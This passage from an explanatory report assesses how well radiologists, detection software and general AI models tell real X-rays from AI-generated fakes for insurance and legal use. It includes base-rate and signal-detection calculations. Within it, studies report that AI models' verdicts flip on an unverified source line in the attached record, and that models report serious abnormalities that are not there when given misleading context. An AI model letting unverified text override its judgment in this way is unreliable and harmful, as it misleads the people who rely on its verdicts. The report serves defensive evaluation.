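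After the main test, each radiologist saw the image-conditioned fakes they had missed again, this time next to a real X-ray showing the same condition, and had to pick the fake. They were right for 79.1% of the images from gpt-image-2 and 84.4% of those from the Google model, where guessing would give 50%. The published counts also show how each radiologist did on the image-conditioned fakes from both models combined:

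| Years of experience | Caught when shown alone | Missed fakes then picked out beside a real X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 278 of 640 (43%) | 354 of 362 (98%) |
| 16 | 193 of 640 (30%) | 411 of 447 (92%) |
| 13 | 324 of 640 (51%) | 223 of 316 (71%) |
| 4 | 75 of 640 (12%) | 391 of 565 (69%) |

The radiologist with 20 years of experience had missed more than half of the fakes, but recognised nearly all of those when there was something to compare them with. The fakes therefore still looked different from real X-rays in 2026, at least to this reader. The least experienced radiologist did worst in both tests, but four people are too few to show that experience matters, and the larger studies found no sign that it does.

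The comparison made the task easier because the radiologists could see what real grain and edges look like, and they knew that exactly one of the two images was fake. An adjuster comparing a suspicious X-ray with one from a textbook has only the first advantage. The real X-ray in each pair came from a different patient, so the experiment did not test whether earlier images of the same patient help.

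Several other limits affect all the results. The real X-rays all came from one hospital and covered only four chest conditions. The radiologists saw exported pictures cropped to squares instead of the DICOM files they normally use. Fakes made up 80% of the images, but the radiologists called only about 38% of the images fake, so they probably expected far fewer. Telling them the true share might have raised their sensitivity but also caused more false alarms.

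Wang and colleagues did not record which signs the radiologists relied on, either. They suggest rib outlines, lung texture, noise and edge sharpness as possible signs. It is therefore unclear whether smooth bones or symmetrical lungs still give away images from the newer models. Some signs probably remain, but nobody seems to have an up-to-date list of them.

### Does training help?

Blum recommends the public quiz by Tordjman and colleagues to journalists, and it is a good way to find out how hard the task is. But neither Blum nor RSNA reports any data on whether people improve by taking it. Its AI-generated images come from the study, so they show patterns typical of generators from 2025 or earlier.

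The most relevant trial of training used ordinary photographs. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation with 50 AI-generated and seven real examples, and then judged another 40. Half the analysts got the two sets of images in reverse order, so that an easier second set could not explain an improvement. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points).

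Most of the gain came from real photographs, which the analysts recognised as real 14 points more often than before. This is encouraging, because training can easily make people suspicious of real images too. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Matthew Groh, who gave the presentation, explains in Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) that real images are harder to confirm, because one clear flaw can prove that an image is fake, whereas a real image has only "the absence of artifacts".

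Every analyst in the trial received the training, so practice on the first 40 images could explain some of the improvement. The confidence interval for the gain on real photographs runs from 0.7 to 27.7 points, so the true gain could be tiny. Much of the presentation dealt with things that X-rays don't contain, such as garbled shop signs, odd reflections and waxy skin. It is unclear whether half an hour with good examples would help a radiologist or an adjuster as much.

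According to the same review, Bray and colleagues gave people written checklists without example pictures, but the checklists did not significantly improve their performance. A memo telling claims staff to look for smooth bones and straight spines would therefore probably achieve little. Training for X-rays should use large example images, including real ones with implants, poor exposure and one-sided fractures, and someone would have to replace the fake ones as new generators appear.

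### Checking a particular X-ray

Looking for signs of a fake is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and will catch some fakes. The person checking should write down what seems wrong and where, then consider whether compression, age, an implant or the patient's position could explain it. If the X-ray shows an injury, a second view from the same examination should show it at the same place in the same bone. A mismatch is a better reason for suspicion than an impression that the picture looks too perfect.

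Earlier X-rays of the same patient are the most useful comparison, ideally obtained directly from the hospital that took them. Bones keep much of their individual shape for years, and old healed fractures, bone spurs and surgical screws usually remain visible. If the new image lacks these features without a medical reason, it may show another person or no real person. Later X-rays can also help, because a healing fracture in an adult's arm or leg usually shows new bone after some weeks.

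An X-ray that matches the patient's earlier ones can still be fake. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could use an AI model to add signs of disease to their own normal chest X-ray, and the result would keep much of that person's anatomy. An unusually exact match is a reason to investigate, because two real X-rays of the same person always differ a little in posture, breathing and grain.

Finding nothing wrong is weak evidence that an X-ray is real. Wang's radiologists, who were looking only for fakes, judged 66% of the image-conditioned fakes to be real. A report of "no signs of manipulation visible" should therefore not settle a disputed claim.

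## Running detection software

Software can measure patterns in an image that people don't notice, so it might catch fakes that radiologists miss. In the RSNA announcement, Tordjman called for more detection tools. Researchers have tested detectors built only to classify images as real or AI-generated, as well as general AI models such as ChatGPT, which anyone can ask about an image.

### How a purpose-built detector works

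*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues, October 2026) describes a fairly simple detector for AI-generated chest X-rays. The researchers, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether a medical image database could screen out fakes that people submit as real examinations.

They first shrank each X-ray to 256 by 256 pixels and ran it through DINOv3, a vision model that Meta had trained on ordinary pictures from the web. DINOv3 converts any picture into a list of several thousand numbers that reflect its shapes and textures. A single number usually has no obvious meaning, but similar pictures get similar lists.

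Next, the researchers trained a classifier on the lists for 1,500 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,500 fakes from a generator called Cheff. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that fakes tend to score high and real images low.

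Finally, they had to decide how high a score should count as suspicious. They scored another 3,000 real NIH X-rays that they had not used in training. For each new image, they counted how many of the 3,000 scored at least as high (k) and calculated:

p = (1 + k) / (3,000 + 1)

The detector flags an image as AI-generated if p is 0.05 or less, which means that at most 149 of the 3,000 real X-rays scored at least as high as the image. The detector should wrongly flag about 5% of new real X-rays, provided they resemble the 3,000. Lowering the limit to 0.01 reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more fakes.

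A p of 0.02 means that about 2% of the real X-rays scored at least as high as the image being tested. It is easy to misread this as a 2% chance that the image is real, but that chance also depends on how common fakes are.

On new images from the same two sources, the detector caught all 1,000 Cheff images and raised false alarms on 110 of 2,297 real NIH X-rays (4.8%). It also caught 4,677 of 5,000 images (93.5%) from SynthCheX, a collection of fakes from another generator that the researchers had kept out of the training. The radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues caught fewer than half of the fakes they were shown, but those came from newer OpenAI and Google models, and Shahriyar and colleagues did not test their detector on any of them.

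### Detectors against doctors

In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) compared a detector directly with human experts. For this they assembled MedForensics, a set of 116,000 ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slide, MRI, CT and X-ray images, half of them fake. Twelve generators made the fakes, but only one, Cheff, made X-rays, and only of chests.

Their detector, DSKI, is based on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP mostly captures what a picture shows, which is of little use when a real scan and a fake show the same organ. The researchers therefore added components that respond to fine texture and to unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels. DSKI also compares each new image with 16 real and 16 fake stored examples. Together, these two additions raised its accuracy from 70.9% to 91.6%. Of the six image types, accuracy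 was lowest on X-rays, at 83.4%, and highest on ultrasound, at 98.9%.

A radiologist, a pathologist and a gastroenterologist then judged images from their own fields, with 50 real and 50 fake images of each type:

| Expert | Types of image | Expert's accuracy | DSKI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Ultrasound, MRI, CT, X-ray | 72.3% | 89.8% |
| Pathologist | Tissue slides | 74.1% | 95.8% |
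| Gastroenterologist | Endoscopy | 68.5% | 92.0% |

The radiologist's score is close to the 74.8% average in Tordjman's study, so this was probably not an unusually weak reader. Still, the comparison included only one expert per field, and the images were only 256 by 256 pixels. DSKI had also trained on thousands of images from the same generators, while the paper mentions no practice for the doctors. The comparison shows that software can beat an unprepared expert on fakes from generators it has trained on. Li and colleagues published no separate false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many real X-rays DSKI would wrongly flag.

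DSKI's accuracy was 86.6% on retina images from one unfamiliar generator. Adding a few of those images to its stored examples raised accuracy by 2.1 points.

Other detectors have done much worse on images from unfamiliar generators. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a test on AI-generated scientific figures, one detector scored 97.57% on figures from the Google generator it was trained on but 28.40% on figures from an OpenAI one. Training on both raised the average to 95.58%, but that is little evidence of how well the detector would do on a third generator. This is a particular concern for journal editors, since authors can use any generator they like. *CTForensics* (2026), a collection of real and fake CT images, checks for this problem by testing detectors mostly on generators absent from their training.

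### Real X-rays from another hospital

Shahriyar and colleagues also ran their detector on 957 real chest X-rays from a collection at Indiana University, using the same threshold that had worked on the NIH images. The detector wrongly flagged 568 of them (59.4%) as AI-generated.

The likely reason is that the classifier was trained on only two groups of images, real X-rays from NIH and fakes from Cheff, so training gave weight to anything that separated them. Some of the differences were presumably traces of AI generation, but others may have come from how NIH took and stored its X-rays. Hospitals buy machines from different makers, use different settings and processing software, crop the images differently and put different markers in the corners. If a feature is common in NIH's X-rays and rare in Cheff's, an image without it gets a higher score, even if it is a real X-ray from Indiana.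 The researchers acknowledge this by calling their classifiers "collection discriminators".

The 5% limit holds only if the new real images are like random draws from the source of the 3,000 X-rays used to set the threshold. X-rays from another hospital are not, so the limit is not guaranteed for them.

A stricter threshold helped less than one might hope. What helped more was replacing DINOv3 with the image-reading part of MedGemma, a medical AI model from Google:

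| Source of the numbers | Planned false alarm rate | SynthCheX fakes caught | False alarms, NIH | False alarms, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 5% | 93.5% | 4.8% | 59.4% |
| DINOv3 | 1% | 86.8% | 1.1% | 39.1% |
| MedGemma | 5% | 93.5% | 4.7% | 15.9% |
| MedGemma | 1% | 84.2% | 1.2% | 6.4% |

The two versions of the software performed almost identically on the NIH X-rays and the fakes, so a buyer who saw only those results would have no reason to prefer either. But on the Indiana X-rays, one version raised nearly four times as many false alarms as the other at the 5% setting. Even the better version's false alarm rate there was three to six times the planned rate.

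The experiment doesn't identify which differences between the hospitals mattered. The researchers also built a much cruder detector from six simple measurements, including average brightness and contrast, and it flagged only 27 of the Indiana X-rays. So a plain difference in brightness or contrast probably doesn't explain the 568 false alarms. (The crude detector is no solution, because it missed 44% of the SynthCheX fakes.)

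Routine compression also makes the detector less reliable. When the researchers saved images as medium-quality JPGs, it flagged 820 of 1,000 real NIH X-rays as fake. After they reset the threshold to prevent these false alarms, it caught only 486 of 1,000 SynthCheX fakes.

Another detector has shown a similar weakness. Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, examined MedForge-Reasoner, which gives written reasons for its verdicts and can mark the altered area. It was 99.2% accurate on images like those in its training. In tests meant to resemble everyday use, it called 40% of real scans fake, and its accuracy fell to 77% on images from an unfamiliar generator. Shahriyar and colleagues tried the same detector on 300 of their real NIH X-rays and 300 Cheff images. It called 178 of the real X-rays fake and 127 of the Cheff images real. The Cheff result is less surprising, because the detector's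 developers had built it to find local alterations, not images that are fake throughout.

Chen and Feng reduced the problem without retraining the detector. In each of 20 rounds, they gave it 40 images, revealed the correct answers, and had it write notes on its mistakes and write small programs to measure images. They kept a change only if it passed a check on separate images. The share of real images it recognised rose from 60% to 80%, and to 91% when it could also look up earlier mistakes. Accuracy on the unfamiliar generator rose to 89.5%. These gains are large, but they required hundreds of images whose origin was already certain, and a detector that rejects 9% to 20% of real scans would still cast doubt on honest claimants.

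### Asking a general AI model

Many people will upload a suspicious X-ray to a chatbot. The four general models in Tordjman's study scored between 56% and 85% on the ChatGPT images. Two later tests include models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, *GazeVaLM*, GPT 5.2 Thinking did best of the six models and Gemini 3 Pro came second with 66.7%, but the radiologists beat both. The other test included Gemini 3 Flash and examined the text that comes with an image, which matters a great deal in an insurance claim.

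For that test, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Text Over Image*, took real chest X-rays of adults and children, along with photographs of skin conditions, and used a Google model to turn each image into a fake showing a different diagnosis. They then asked 17 AI models whether the images were real, sometimes showing the image alone and sometimes adding a short record with the patient's details and diagnosis. Some versions of the record also had a line for the image's source. Because the image was the same in every version, any change in a model's verdict had to come from the text or from random variation in the model's answers.

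When the source line indicated that an AI tool had edited the image, the models' accuracy on real images fell by an average of 61.1 percentage points. The largest version of MedGemma correctly classified 97.6% of the real adult X-rays with the basic record, but classified all of them as fake when the line was added. The models also detected far more of the fakes with this line, but they were evidently relying on the label, since many had detected few fakes from the image alone.

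The models give more weight to an unverified line of text saying that AI edited the image than to everything else. Such a line is a reasonable cause for doubt, but anyone who prepares a file can type one. A vaguer label, "AI-preprocessed", also caused some false alarms, which is a more realistic concern because a hospital might legitimately use AI to reduce noise in a genuine X-ray.

A line in the record naming a hospital as the source had little effect on the models' verdicts on real images. But it reversed 46% to 75% of their correct verdicts on fakes, depending on the set of images. These percentages are based on few images because the models had caught few fakes without the line. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, caught 19% of the fake children's X-rays with the basic record and 12% when the record named a hospital.

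Telling a model to ignore the source line did not work well. When Chiu and colleagues tried this on the 488 real adult X-rays that MedGemma had got wrong because of the AI label, the model got only 17.2% right. When they showed it the images without any text, it got 91.8% right. So anyone who consults a general model should leave out the claim file, the patient's history and their own suspicions. Leaving out the text removes its influence but doesn't make the model good at spotting fakes, and the 91.8% is for real X-rays only.

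No published test seems to measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 can tell real X-rays from fake ones, but a related experiment suggests that context still sways them. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 to describe AI-generated photographs of patients. In 40 of the photographs, the visible finding was mostly harmless, such as ordinary acne. Shown these alone, the models reported serious abnormalities that weren't there 25% to 37.5% of the time. Adding a real chest X-ray that suggested an unrelated disease raised this to between 45% and 57.5%, though the increase for Gemini was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra, for example, correctly described a birthmark shown alone but called it bruising when the X-ray suggested an injury. The experiment didn't test whether the models can detect fakes, but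 it is a good reason to keep other material out of the conversation when asking them about an X-ray.

### A company's claim of 100%

In May 2026, AI or Not announced that its detection software had caught 100% of the fakes in the public image set from Tordjman's study, with an overall accuracy of 95%. The software wrongly flagged 7.8% of the real X-rays as fake. The company ran the test itself, although the test is labeled independent in the headline.

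The result is promising, and the test set covers spines and limbs as well as chests. The company also published its verdict on every image and stated that none of the images had been in its training data. But all the fakes came from GPT-4o, so the test doesn't measure how well the software detects fakes from other generators. The announcement also doesn't give the number of images. The 92.21% matches 71 of 77, and the study used 77 real X-rays. But if there were also 77 fakes, the overall accuracy would be 96%, so the mix may have been different. With 77 of each, the results would be consistent with an actual miss rate of up to about 5% and an actual false alarm rate of 4% to 16%, because of chance alone.

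In a convincing test, an outside group would choose images the company had never had access to. The fakes should come from several generators, including those from 2026, and the real X-rays from many hospitals. All the images should be saved in the same file format with the same compression, or the software could score well by telling a PNG from a JPG. The company would also have to fix its threshold before the test.

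### What to ask before relying on a detector

A buyer should ask which generators, by name and version, the developers tested the detector on, and which of those they left out of its training. The list should include gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, the two models in Wang's study. The tests should also cover fakes made by altering a real X-ray, since a detector may do well on wholly invented images and badly on altered ones, or the reverse. An insurer that mostly handles broken wrists and ankles needs results for those body parts, but all the academic detector tests described here used chest X-rays.

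The next thing to find out is which hospitals and machines supplied the real X-rays, and what the false alarm rate was for each, because an average can hide a high rate at some of them. If 90% of an insurer's real X-rays come from hospitals where the detector wrongly flags 5%, and the other 10% come from hospitals where it wrongly flags 59%, the overall rate is about 10%. That may look tolerable, but most honest patients from the second group would come under suspicion.

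The most important figure is the detector's false alarm rate on the buyer's own images, which no vendor can supply. To measure it, the buyer needs X-rays known to be real, preferably obtained directly from the hospitals that took them, and in the form in which the buyer normally receives images. If claimants usually send phone photos of a screen, the test should use those. Fifty images are too few, because even if the detector flags none of them, the true rate could be as high as 7%. If it flags 50 out of 1,000, the true rate is probably between 4% and 6.5%.

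If the software flags too many real X-rays as fake, the vendor can raise the threshold. The buyer should then test the new setting on a fresh set of real X-rays, and on known fakes to see how many the software now misses. The buyer should repeat the whole check when the vendor updates the software or a hospital replaces its X-ray machines.

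## How common faked X-rays are, and what a suspicion is worth

A radiologist's suspicion or a detector's warning is more likely to be right when fakes are common than when they are rare. An insurer or a court therefore needs the base rate, the share of AI-generated images among the X-rays it receives. Nobody seems to have published this figure.

### Warnings and confirmed cases

Tordjman warned RSNA that fake X-rays could be used in fraudulent lawsuits, and that hackers could break into a hospital's network and insert them to change patients' diagnoses. According to Rheumatology Republic, the researchers also worried about people with Munchausen's syndrome, who feign illness, and about someone adding manipulated images to the public collections that developers use to train medical AI. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who specialises in image integrity, told *Nature* in March 2026 that the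 results were "both disturbing and not very surprising". *AI-generated medical scans prove nearly indistinguishable from reality* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Bik saw risks for research, clinical work, insurance claims and legal proceedings. Wang and colleagues also saw risks for disability and occupational certificates. Legal experts are already looking for ways to keep such forgeries away from juries, according to Gizmodo's *Doctors Struggle to Spot AI-Generated X-Rays, Raising Scam Risks*.

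All of these are judgements about what people could do with the technology. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study actual fraud.

By early December 2026, no English-language news outlet seems to have reported a confirmed case of an AI-generated X-ray in an insurance claim or a lawsuit. There may be cases that only the press in other countries has covered, or that only an insurer and its lawyers know about. Any count would also miss the most successful fakes, because nobody has noticed them.

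In a related case in June 2025, the US Department of Justice announced charges against two executives of Pakistani marketing companies for using AI to fake audio recordings of patients agreeing to receive products. The patients were on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. According to the charges, the fake consent and stolen patient data supported about $703 million in fraudulent claims. In *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, Recamara (2026) describes this case in detail but calls fake medical images only "an emerging concern". Highmark, a US health insurer, is introducing software that looks for anomalies in medical images, which suggests that it takes the risk seriously but not that it has caught anyone.

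People can also fake injuries without an image generator. In October 2026, investigators in New York arrested 16 people who had allegedly staged car crashes and faked injuries to claim almost $500,000 from insurers, according to Claims Journal's *New York Arrests 16 in Crackdown on Staged Insurance Crashes* (2026). The article's summary of the accusations doesn't mention AI.

### What insurers have counted

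UK insurers detected at least 98,400 fraudulent claims worth £1.16 billion in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025). Motor insurance accounted for 51,700 of them.

Aviva, a large UK insurer, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). This was a company record, but the total now includes brands acquired from Direct Line, so it is hard to compare with earlier years. More importantly, it covers all kinds of fraud, with or without AI. Aviva said it was seeing more AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but eWeek gives no separate figure for them.

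It is a mistake to quote the whole £233 million as the cost of AI fraud, but an entry in the AI incident database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, attributes the full sum to AI. *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* states that fraudsters' use of AI tools led to over £230 million in fraudulent claims. The entry's text is labelled as written by AI.

Even a count of AI-generated car photos would be a poor guide to the number of fake X-rays. Drivers usually take their own photos of the damage, so a fake photo may be all that a fraudster needs at first. A real X-ray comes from a hospital or clinic, which should also have a record of the appointment, a bill and a doctor's notes, so someone with only a fake picture has more to explain. Aviva saw exaggerated injury claims after car accidents, but many such claims need no X-ray. Whiplash, for example,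 usually doesn't show on one.

### Surveys and estimates

More than a third of US consumers (36%) would consider digitally altering an image or document for an insurance claim, according to *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) by Verisk, which sells data and anti-fraud services to insurers. The full study (Verisk, 2026) more carefully describes the 36% as people who called themselves at least "somewhat likely" to improve their case with a small edit that the insurer's rules forbid. A small edit might be no more than brightening a photo, which 52% of the 1,000 consumers considered acceptable. Only 13% accepted creating a photo of damage that had never happened, the survey's nearest equivalent to inventing a fracture. People who call an edit acceptable in a survey may still never make one.

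Verisk also surveyed 300 insurance claims professionals, 99% of whom had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents. But the 99% would include anyone who had seen just one in their career, so such documents could still be very rare. The respondents worked in property, casualty and life insurance, in reinsurance and for outside administrators, and the study doesn't list health insurers among their employers.

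Guesses about the frequency of fraud are even less useful. In Verisk's survey, 29% of consumers thought that people manipulated claim documents with AI more than half the time, which can hardly be true. Claims handlers should be better informed, but their estimates are also guesses. Sprout.ai, which sells automation to insurers, surveyed UK handlers in 2024. Claims Journal's *Survey* (2024) reports that 19% of them believed one claim in four came with fake documents made or altered with AI or other digital tools.

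The OECD database entry *AI-Powered Editing Tools Drive Surge in Insurance Fraud in the US* classifies the Verisk survey as an AI incident in which harm has already occurred, based on insurers' impressions of a sharp rise in manipulated submissions.

Estimates of total fraud also vary widely. Recamara cites an estimate of up to $480 billion a year for US healthcare alone, from the National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association, an industry body. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud puts healthcare fraud at about $105 billion and fraud across all kinds of US insurance at $308.6 billion. AI is fuelling a major rise in insurance fraud, according to a new report covered in *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* (Cawley, November 2026). But a rise in insurance fraud overall doesn't show how many X-rays are fake.

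The calculations below therefore use two assumed base rates, 1% and 10%. Even 1% may be too high for the full set of X-rays that an insurer receives.

### What a radiologist's suspicion is worth

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 X-rays, 10 of them AI-generated, and a radiologist with the average scores from Tordjman's study checks them all. With a sensitivity of 69.1%, the radiologist flags about 7 of the 10 fakes. The radiologist also flags 19.6% of the 990 real X-rays, or about 194, because the specificity is 80.4%. About 7 of the 201 flagged images are fake, so a flag is right about 3% of the time.

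The general formula, with all rates written as fractions, is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If 100 of the 1,000 X-rays are fake, the radiologist flags about 69 fakes and 176 real images, so about 28% of the flagged images are fake. For half of the flagged images to be fake, about 22% of all the X-rays would have to be fake. The best radiologist in Tordjman's study was 92% accurate. If that radiologist was equally accurate with real and fake images, and 1% of the X-rays were fake, still only about 10% of the images they flagged would be fake.

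Flags were right far more often in the reader studies because so many of the images were fake. Wang and colleagues, whose image set was 80% fake, warned that a "synthetic" label would probably be less reliable where fakes are rare. Their radiologists flagged images as synthetic 2,403 times, and 96% of those flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 6% of flags would be correct if 1% of images were fake.

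A flag that is right 3% of the time can still help an insurer decide which claims to investigate. An insurer that could investigate only 201 of the 1,000 claims would find about 2 of the 10 fakes by choosing at random, and about 7 by choosing the flagged claims. But it would be unfair to reject a claim because of the flag, since about 194 of the 201 flagged claimants would have sent a real X-ray. In the Verisk survey, 36% of consumers said one of their top concerns about AI-driven fraud was that a legitimate claim would be mistakenly flagged and denied.

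If the radiologist does not flag an X-ray, that is also evidence, though weak, that it is real. At a base rate of 1%, about 0.4% of the X-rays that the radiologist accepts are fake, and at a base rate of 10%, about 4% are.

The right base rate for a particular X-ray is the share of fakes among X-rays like it. That share is presumably higher for X-rays that claimants email than for files that come directly from a hospital, and higher still when there are already good reasons to doubt the claimant's story. If a quarter of the X-rays in such claims were fake, a flag would be right about 54% of the time. But if the radiologist knew about the doubts, they may have influenced the flag, and the adjuster could be counting the same evidence twice.

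### What a detector's flag is worth

The same calculation works for software. The table shows the results for 1,000 X-rays, rounded to whole images:

| Who or what does the checking | Fakes flagged, out of 10 | Real X-rays flagged, out of 990 | Flags that are right at a base rate of 1% | Flags that are right at a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tordjman's radiologists | 7 | 194 | 3% | 28% |
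| Wang's radiologists | 5 | 75 | 6% | 40% |
| Shahriyar's detector, familiar X-rays | 9 | 47 | 16% | 68% |
| Same detector, Indiana X-rays | 9 | 588 | under 2% | 15% |
| MedGemma version, Indiana X-rays | 9 | 157 | 6% | 40% |
| AI or Not | 10 | 77 | 11% | 59% |

Flags from Shahriyar and colleagues' detector would be several times as likely to be correct as the average radiologist's if the real X-rays came from the source used in its training. On the Indiana X-rays, its flags would be nearly worthless. The detector would flag about 597 of the 1,000 images and find 9 of the 10 fakes, but 597 images chosen at random would contain about 6 fakes.

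The Indiana collection contained no fakes, so the sensitivity in those two rows is an assumption taken from the test on SynthCheX images. The real figure could be higher or lower. The false alarm rates were measured, and they account for most of the difference.

AI or Not reported 100% sensitivity in its own test on GPT-4o images. With that sensitivity it would flag every fake, but if only 1% of images were fake, about eight in nine of its flags would still be wrong. A buyer who expects few fakes should therefore care more about reducing false alarms than about catching the last few fakes. In the Verisk study, 38% of insurance professionals complained that their tools missed too many frauds, and 35% that they produced too many false positives.

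### Were the fakes of 2026 harder to recognise?

Wang's radiologists caught 45.0% of the fakes and Tordjman's caught 69.1%, but Wang's also mistook fewer real X-rays for fakes, 7.6% against 19.6%. The statistic d′ shows how much of the gap in detection came from Wang's radiologists being more reluctant to call an image fake.

The idea behind d′ is that each image makes an impression on the reader, somewhere on a scale from "clearly real" to "clearly fake". Real images give a bell curve of impressions, and fakes give a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards "clearly fake". The reader calls an image fake if the impression exceeds a certain threshold. A cautious reader sets a high threshold, which reduces both false alarms and catches. The distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is d′, and it doesn't depend on the threshold:

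d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, the centre of the curve, and z(0.84) is about 1.

For Tordjman's radiologists, z(0.691) is 0.499 and z(0.196) is −0.856, so d′ is about 1.35. For Wang's, the values are −0.125 and −1.434, so d′ is about 1.31. If Tordjman's radiologists had kept the same ability but been as cautious as Wang's, they would have caught about 47% of the fakes. So the greater caution of Wang's radiologists can explain about 22 of the 24 percentage points between the two sensitivities.

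The results for the different kinds of fake in Wang's study are another matter:

| Generator | d′, from text alone | d′, from a real X-ray and text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 1.78 | 1.12 |

The radiologists saw all the images mixed together, so caution can't explain these differences. The image-conditioned fakes from gpt-image-2 were harder to recognise. On a set with equal numbers of real and fake images, a reader with no bias towards either answer would sort about 75% correctly with a d′ of 1.35 and about 68% with a d′ of 0.91. Wang's radiologists caught 30.2%, but less cautious readers with a d′ of 0.91 and the false alarm rate of Tordjman's radiologists would have caught about 52%.

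All of these d′ values are calculated from pooled figures; the researchers did not publish them. Pooling readers with different thresholds usually makes d′ too low, and Wang's four radiologists differed greatly in how many fakes they caught. The two studies also used different images, and Wang's radiologists knew what disease each image was supposed to show. The newer fakes could have been harder to spot, with this extra information making up for it.

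A flag is also more likely to be right when the radiologist is more cautious. The two groups had nearly the same d′, but if 1% of X-rays were fake, a flag from Wang's radiologists would be right about 6% of the time, against 3% for Tordjman's. Wang's radiologists would also miss more fakes. An insurer that asks a radiologist for an opinion should therefore find out how sure the radiologist has to be before calling an image fake.

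### Combining several weak checks

An insurer may not be able to settle whether an X-ray is fake even with flags from several radiologists. Tordjman's radiologists flagged 69.1% of fakes and 19.6% of real X-rays, so a fake is about 3.5 times as likely to be flagged. If 1% of X-rays are fake, the odds that a given one is fake are 1 to 99, and one flag raises them to 3.5 to 99. A flag from a second, equally good radiologist multiplies the odds by 3.5 again, to about 12.4 to 99, or an 11% chance that the image is fake. Four flags would bring the chance to 61%.

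But this multiplication is correct only if the radiologists' verdicts are independent once we know whether the image is real or fake. In particular, a real X-ray that misled the first radiologist must be no more likely than any other real X-ray to mislead the second. That is doubtful, because osteoporosis or heavy image compression can make a bone look suspiciously smooth to both radiologists.

Suppose the second radiologist flags 80% of the fakes that the first one caught, but also half of the real X-rays that the first one wrongly flagged. The second flag then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the chance that the image is fake rises to about 5% instead of 11%. If the second radiologist always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 3%, no matter how confident they are.

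The radiologists in Wang's study agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on which fakes to flag, especially for the image-conditioned ones. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a second opinion. But the value of a second flag depends just as much on how often two radiologists wrongly flag the same real X-ray, and the published agreement figures cover only fakes.

Several signs listed by one person may also share a single cause. Saving an X-ray as a small JPG can smooth the bones, remove the grain and soften the edges of a fracture, so an adjuster who notices all three may not have three independent pieces of evidence. A detector's flag on the same file may not add much, because compression made Shahriyar's detector flag most real X-rays.

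Two checks may make the same errors less often if they test for different things. Shahriyar and colleagues combined their detector with a second check that used MedGemma to assess whether each X-ray's technical quality was adequate. If the two checks erred independently on real X-rays, 1,635 of the 2,297 familiar ones should have passed both, and exactly 1,635 did. Of the 5,000 SynthCheX fakes, about 172 should have passed both if the errors were independent, and 152 did.

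Even so, the combination worked badly as a test for fakes. An image had to pass both checks, and the quality check rejected many real X-rays, so together they rejected 28.8% of the real images. If 1% of X-rays were fake, only about 3% of the rejected images would be fake, compared with 16% of those flagged by the detector alone. Flagging only images that failed both checks would raise that share to about 26%, going by the published counts, but would catch only 43% of the fakes.

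The quality check would also have been unfair to the sickest patients. It passed 83.1% of X-rays taken in the usual standing view but only 47.5% of those taken with the beam entering from the front, a view common for patients who cannot stand.

The measured sensitivities may not apply to a fraudster who picks the most convincing of many fakes. Shahriyar and colleagues had an AI model select 20 images from 1,000 SynthCheX fakes without access to the results of the two checks. One or two of the 20 passed both checks, depending on the selection method, compared with two of 20 chosen at random. The test showed no sign that selection helped, but with so few images only a large effect would have been visible.

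Two detectors trained on the same images are more likely to share their mistakes. The first version of Shahriyar's detector wrongly flagged 568 of the 957 Indiana X-rays as fake, and the second wrongly flagged 152. If their errors were independent, both would flag about 90 of the same images. If the second version's errors were all among the first's, both would flag 152, and checking with the first version would not catch any of the second's false alarms. To find out how much two detectors' agreement is worth, an insurer would have to run both on X-rays known to be real, from the hospitals it deals with, and count how many both flag.

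## Establishing where an X-ray came from

Radiologists and detectors can make the same mistakes because they all judge the image. A hospital's records don't depend on how the image looks. Shahriyar and colleagues concluded from their detector tests that no check of the pixels can establish that an examination took place. They recommend assessing separately whether the image is technically good enough, whether it looks AI-generated, and whether an outside record supports the claim that it comes from a real examination. The answer to the third question can be "verified", "unsupported" or "unknown".

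They tested this on eight X-rays, paired with different claims about origin and purpose. A rule that required a supporting record rejected every unsupported claim of a real examination. When they also ran the quality check and the detector on four examinations with verified records, only two passed. Four images prove little, but the result makes sense because once a hospital has confirmed that an X-ray is real, a detector has few fakes left to find and can still raise false alarms.

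### Getting the original from the hospital

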